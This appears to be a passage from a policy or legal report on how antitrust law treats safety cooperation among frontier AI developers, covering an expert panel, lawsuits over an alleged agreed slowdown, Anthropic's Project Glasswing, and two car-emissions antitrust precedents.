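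One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel thinks courts and agencies should not weigh lost competition against other benefits, arguing that this is beyond the agencies' remit and expertise. If safety could justify a restraint, other industries would ask for the same treatment for whatever social or economic aims were in fashion. This is a good reason not to stretch the rule of reason, but a weaker objection to a statute, because Congress can protect one kind of agreement without giving judges a general power to excuse others.

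The Supreme Court said in *Professional Engineers* that an industry that thinks competition unsuitable for it may ask Congress for an exemption. The case therefore provides the best legal argument for a statute that covers coordinated delay. Agency guidance could not replace such a statute. Mondaq notes that courts may find guidance persuasive, but a judge in a private suit would still have to follow the Supreme Court, even if the Justice Department had promised not to sue.

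### Clarity or entrenchment

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson fears that AI companies want protection from competitors more than from lawsuits. He said in September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption, and that combining an exemption with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both.

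The danger he describes could arise even if everyone acts in good faith. For example, the three largest developers might agree on an expensive set of safety tests, which Congress then makes compulsory. The large companies could spread the cost over billions of dollars in sales, while a start-up might have to give up. The exemption would protect the meetings at which the large companies chose the tests, so the start-up could not easily challenge them.

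Some smaller technology companies, lawmakers and regulators share this worry, according to PYMNTS. The smaller companies have an interest in keeping larger rivals from setting the terms of competition, but they would also be the first to suffer if those rivals did. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". They also propose a way to structure safety talks between rivals, so they object to the exemption but not to all such talks.

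Supporters reply that the present uncertainty favours large companies. Just Security points out that the Forum has no start-ups among its members, and that smaller developers have fewer lawyers to tell them what they may share. A statute would protect them on the same terms as Google. The point about legal costs is fair, but a right to cooperate does little for small developers if larger ones exclude them, and the federal bill does not require developers to admit smaller rivals to their discussions. Requiring participants to share safety findings with any qualified developer would answer Ferguson more directly, though it would also spread sensitive information more widely.

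Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, as saying in March that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now", because at least five leading laboratories keep overtaking one another. He was warning enforcers against intervening, not defending an antitrust exemption. His reasoning supports an exemption for exchanging warnings, since the laboratories would still compete, but counts against an exemption for agreed delays because they would suspend that competition.

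Ferguson also has an institutional interest, because the federal bill gives the power to seek injunctions to the Attorney General and not to the FTC. However, he does not oppose all official reassurance. Felstead notes that in 2024 Ferguson voted against withdrawing the agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors. New guidelines could explain which exchanges are safe without taking away anyone's power to sue.

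A bad definition would also do more harm in a statute than in guidance, because a statute is harder to change. If Congress mistakenly exempted joint work on hallucinations, a competitor might have no case until Congress amended the law. Developers want a statute for the same reason, since protection that an agency can withdraw next year is a poor basis for a long project.

### The Chamber of Commerce's expert panel

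In November 2026 the Chamber, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires "slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities". Six of the seven answers it published rejected a statutory exemption. The seventh said explicit coordination needed "an exemption or guidance", without choosing between them. Five of the seven, including that one, said agency guidance could be useful.

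The experts had different reasons for opposing an exemption. One thought major developers had shown they lack the incentive to keep AI safe, and wanted regulation before release instead. Another admitted that companies might avoid useful cooperation without an exemption, but thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety under current law. A third doubted that Congress could write a sensible single exemption, and also wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

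These answers show that specialists can have serious objections to an exemption, but they are poor evidence of how many do. The Chamber chose the panel, did not name the respondents and did not say how many replies it received. One of the two positions it offered combined an exemption with guidance, so choosing it did not show whether an expert wanted the exemption, the guidance or both.

The Chamber asked about slowing down, the hardest form of cooperation to defend. An expert who opposed an exemption for that might still support one for joint testing or for sharing information about stolen models. Guidance without a statute, the popular compromise on the panel, is also least useful for slowing down, because guidance cannot remove the obstacle that *Professional Engineers* creates. The Chamber did not ask the experts to define safety cooperation, so two who both wanted guidance may have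 had quite different projects in mind.

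## Disputes over the scope of safety collaboration

Subscribers have sued four AI developers over an alleged agreement to slow down, and critics have questioned whether a security consortium led by Anthropic is lawful. Two older cases about car pollution raise similar problems. All four disputes are mainly about what rivals promised each other or who got access to a technology, not whether a piece of research counted as safety work.

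### The subscribers' lawsuit over a slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, which requires a judge to certify the case as a class action.

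The plaintiffs allege that the companies reached their agreement largely in public and on a single day. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably within hours. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

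The subscribers say that they pay for services that improve because developers compete, so if the developers agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", subscribers will pay the same price for a worse product. Holland & Knight accept that a court could treat a limit on the quality or pace of production as an output restriction. On this theory, capability-enhancing work is what competition is supposed to deliver, but people who want to exclude it from safety partnerships see it as a danger.

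The subscribers sued six days after the essay appeared, and it is hard to see what they had lost by then. A court can issue an injunction against a threatened loss, but it can award triple damages only for an actual one. To calculate that loss, the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good the models would have become without the alleged agreement.

The plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down on its own for safety reasons. They also accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On their view, OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training after the July attack on Hugging Face would therefore be lawful. They would call the same pause a violation if OpenAI had made it because its rivals promised to pause too, though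 an outsider who saw only the pause could not tell whether there had been such a promise.

### What the executives agreed to

Only some of Amodei's three-part proposal involves coordinated delay. As Holland & Knight summarise it, each company would first let independent evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. This step requires no agreement between competitors, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others.

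Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain rate would have to pass agreed safety checks before its developer could release it or develop it further. Limits might also apply to computing power, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. The last part would extend coordination to non-democratic governments and include international inspections.

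An executive who publicly agreed with Amodei may have been endorsing the evaluators, the limits or just the general aim. Amodei also wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, which suggests he was proposing an agreement and did not think he had already made one. Altman's reply is more useful to the plaintiffs because, while he welcomed consistent federal safety requirements, he added that OpenAI could begin the work before Congress passed a law or anyone granted an antitrust exemption. OpenAI could answer that he meant work each company can do alone, such as letting in evaluators.

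The plaintiffs face two well-established obstacles. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required antitrust plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, because competitors often behave alike without one. The Court has also protected joint appeals to government from antitrust liability since 1961. The July statement asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, so on its own it probably counts as a protected appeal.

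The plaintiffs' position is much stronger if they can prove an agreement. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Professional Engineers*. Holland & Knight think a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a naked restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to restrict competition.

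A definition of safety research would do little to settle this case, because the alleged agreement is about the pace of development. The press accounts mention no complaint about shared jailbreaks, joint tests or pooled research. Two of the defendants could set up the joint laboratory without doing what the subscribers object to, as long as each remained free to train and release its own models.

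The definition could matter if the companies defended a delay as part of a research project. Courts treat a restraint more leniently if it is reasonably necessary to a lawful collaboration, so the companies might argue that they had to hold back their models until they finished a joint study of deception. The court would then have to decide what the study covered and whether it required the delay. A project described only as "AI safety research" could be used to justify a delay of almost any length, so a judge would have good reason to demand a more precise description.

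### The state of the case and a lawsuit with the opposite aim

The reported rulings so far concern procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the plaintiffs urged the judge on 27 October to refuse. By 16 November the judge had rejected the company's attempt to separate itself, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

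By early December no court appeared to have ruled on whether the companies made an agreement, and the class action was still only proposed. The dispute over arbitration matters to other developers because arbitrators usually work in private and their decisions do not bind courts, so an arbitrated case would give them little guidance.

Four non-profits want a court to order the kind of halt that the subscribers say rivals are not allowed to arrange among themselves. On 12 November they sued the same four developers and Meta in San Francisco Superior Court, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The groups, which include Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, rely on California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems.

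The two lawsuits are compatible under antitrust law, because companies that obey a court order have not agreed with each other to slow down. A settlement would be riskier. If the five developers worked out a pause among themselves and offered it to end the non-profits' case, the subscribers could cite it as an agreement between competitors.

The non-profits have asked the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Read literally, such an order would prevent the joint laboratory from training a small model just to study how deception arises. To allow that research, the judge would have to add an exception that defines safety research more precisely than the frontier AI laws do.

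### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that selected organisations could use its Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a Substack essay, says that members share sensitive technical information and best practices. They also get exclusive access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has described as far more capable than any publicly available system.

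The essay reports that an April analysis in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argued that this arrangement could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. The analysis also accused AI companies of overstating security risks in the past to justify restricting access to their models, but the essay gives no examples. The essay argues more broadly that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. A court applying the rule of reason could object to such an arrangement even if everyone involved sincerely wanted to improve security.

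The strength of the argument depends on which part of Glasswing a plaintiff attacks. A company acting alone can generally choose its customers, so Anthropic's decision to supply some organisations first is fairly easy to defend. Its contracts with them are still agreements under section 1, but courts normally judge agreements between suppliers and customers under the rule of reason. An excluded security company would have to show harm to competition, for instance because rivals with Mythos could offer customers a much better service. It would have a better case if existing members had helped decide whom to exclude, since that would look more like a boycott.

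Members run less risk if they share information only about security flaws. The 2015 cybersecurity Act would cover those exchanges while it remains in force, but not a conversation about what members planned to build with Mythos.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the antitrust argument. The consortium's purpose suggests an obvious defence: attackers could use the same model to find flaws, so defenders need time to fix them first. This is a good reason for a head start, but it weakens as members repair their systems. It also doesn't explain why members should be able to use Mythos for anything else. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software is probably also good at writing it, so a member with exclusive access could gain an advantage in ordinary products.

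For Glasswing, the terms of access therefore matter more than the definition of security work. Members and outsiders would need to know what else members may do with the model, how organisations qualify and when the exclusive period ends. Ownership complicates these terms. Microsoft had early access to Mythos, and according to the essay it also owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals. A rule that limited Microsoft's own use of what it learned but let it pass the information to OpenAI would leave a large gap.

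The essay's broader account of cooperation is less reliable. It says developers share the results of government evaluations "across the group", but Anthropic and OpenAI signed separate testing agreements with the U.S. institute in 2024.

### The European car emissions decision

In July 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had illegally restricted competition over cleaner diesel cars. It fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

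The carmakers had held regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014 about systems that remove nitrogen oxides from exhaust gas by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue can clean the gas more thoroughly, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes, the distance a car should travel between refills and expected average AdBlue consumption. Each could then be confident that the others would not try to win customers by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so.

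The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation raised no competition concerns. They could standardise the neck of the tank through which drivers add AdBlue, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it. Both the permitted and the forbidden discussions concerned the same subject and could be presented as work on cleaner cars. But the permitted work helped each company use the technology, while the unlawful agreement limited how far any of them would exceed the legal minimum.

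AI developers could apply this distinction without settling what safety research is. The joint laboratory could design a common format for accident reports or build software for running tests. Its members could not safely agree to test for no more dangers than the law requires. Such an agreement might look like the "industry-consensus best practices" that the state laws mention, especially if the developers presented it as a common standard. A ban on capability-enhancing work would not prohibit it, because agreeing to test less does not improve anyone's model.

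The analogy is imperfect because European law set numerical limits for nitrogen oxides, so the Commission could say what exceeding the minimum meant. Frontier AI laws mostly require developers to write and follow their own safety protocols, which makes it harder to identify an agreement to do no more than the law demands. The car companies also settled and admitted taking part, so they never contested the Commission's distinction at a full hearing. The Commission reduced the fines partly because it had never before based a cartel decision solely on a restriction of technical development.

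### The 1969 decree on smog-control research

In January 1969, the U.S. Department of Justice sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over a joint programme to develop smog-control equipment. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to share their research and license the resulting patents to each other royalty-free. The government alleged that they had used the programme to avoid competing over the equipment and to delay installing it.

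A shared programme can slow research by changing its members' incentives. If every invention goes to all members at once, none can gain a lead by working harder. Each may also prefer that nobody succeeds too soon. If one carmaker had built a working device, for example, regulators would have learned what they could demand from the others.

The carmakers settled later that year without a trial and without admitting a violation, so no court ruled on whether the programme had delayed the technology. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, barred them from restraining one another's development of the equipment and opened the shared patents to outsiders free of charge.

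Even so, the alleged scheme is a good test of any definition, because the programme would have satisfied all three kinds. Its stated purpose was to reduce pollution, its subject would have been on any list of pollution problems, and it did not make engines more powerful. A charter for AI research could have the same weakness if it defined the permitted work carefully but did not cover what members do outside the partnership. The charter should at least leave each developer free to pursue its own safety research and to adopt a better safeguard before the others. The cooperative research Act already encourages this, since it does not protect most limits on partners' outside research.

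If two developers immediately share every safeguard they invent, each may leave the expensive work to the other, even if both are free to work independently. Keeping safeguards secret would keep them competing but leave the public exposed to dangers that one company already knew how to reduce. There is a strong case for sharing newly found jailbreaks immediately, while in long-term research the partners could run separate teams and compare results at fixed dates.

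### No ruling on a definition of AI safety research

No court or agency appears to have interpreted a definition of AI safety research. Courts and agencies have had little occasion to do so, because Congress has not passed the proposed exemption and the frontier AI laws do not define the term. NIST changed the scope of its consortium by rewriting the agreement, so it did not have to decide whether any particular project fell within the old scope.

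The two car cases cannot fill this gap because a settlement does not show how a court would have ruled on the weakest parts of the case. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial. U.S. antitrust law reflects this by generally preventing private plaintiffs from using a consent decree as automatic proof of a violation if the defendant accepted it before any testimony.

The current disputes are also a poor sample of what developers do together. Subscribers could sue over the alleged slowdown because the executives made their statements in public. If engineers at two companies exchanged a valuable training method and called it safety work, customers would probably never hear about it. The lack of reported lawsuits over joint safety research could therefore mean that developers stay within proper limits, that they do little research together, or that outsiders cannot see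 when they exceed those limits.
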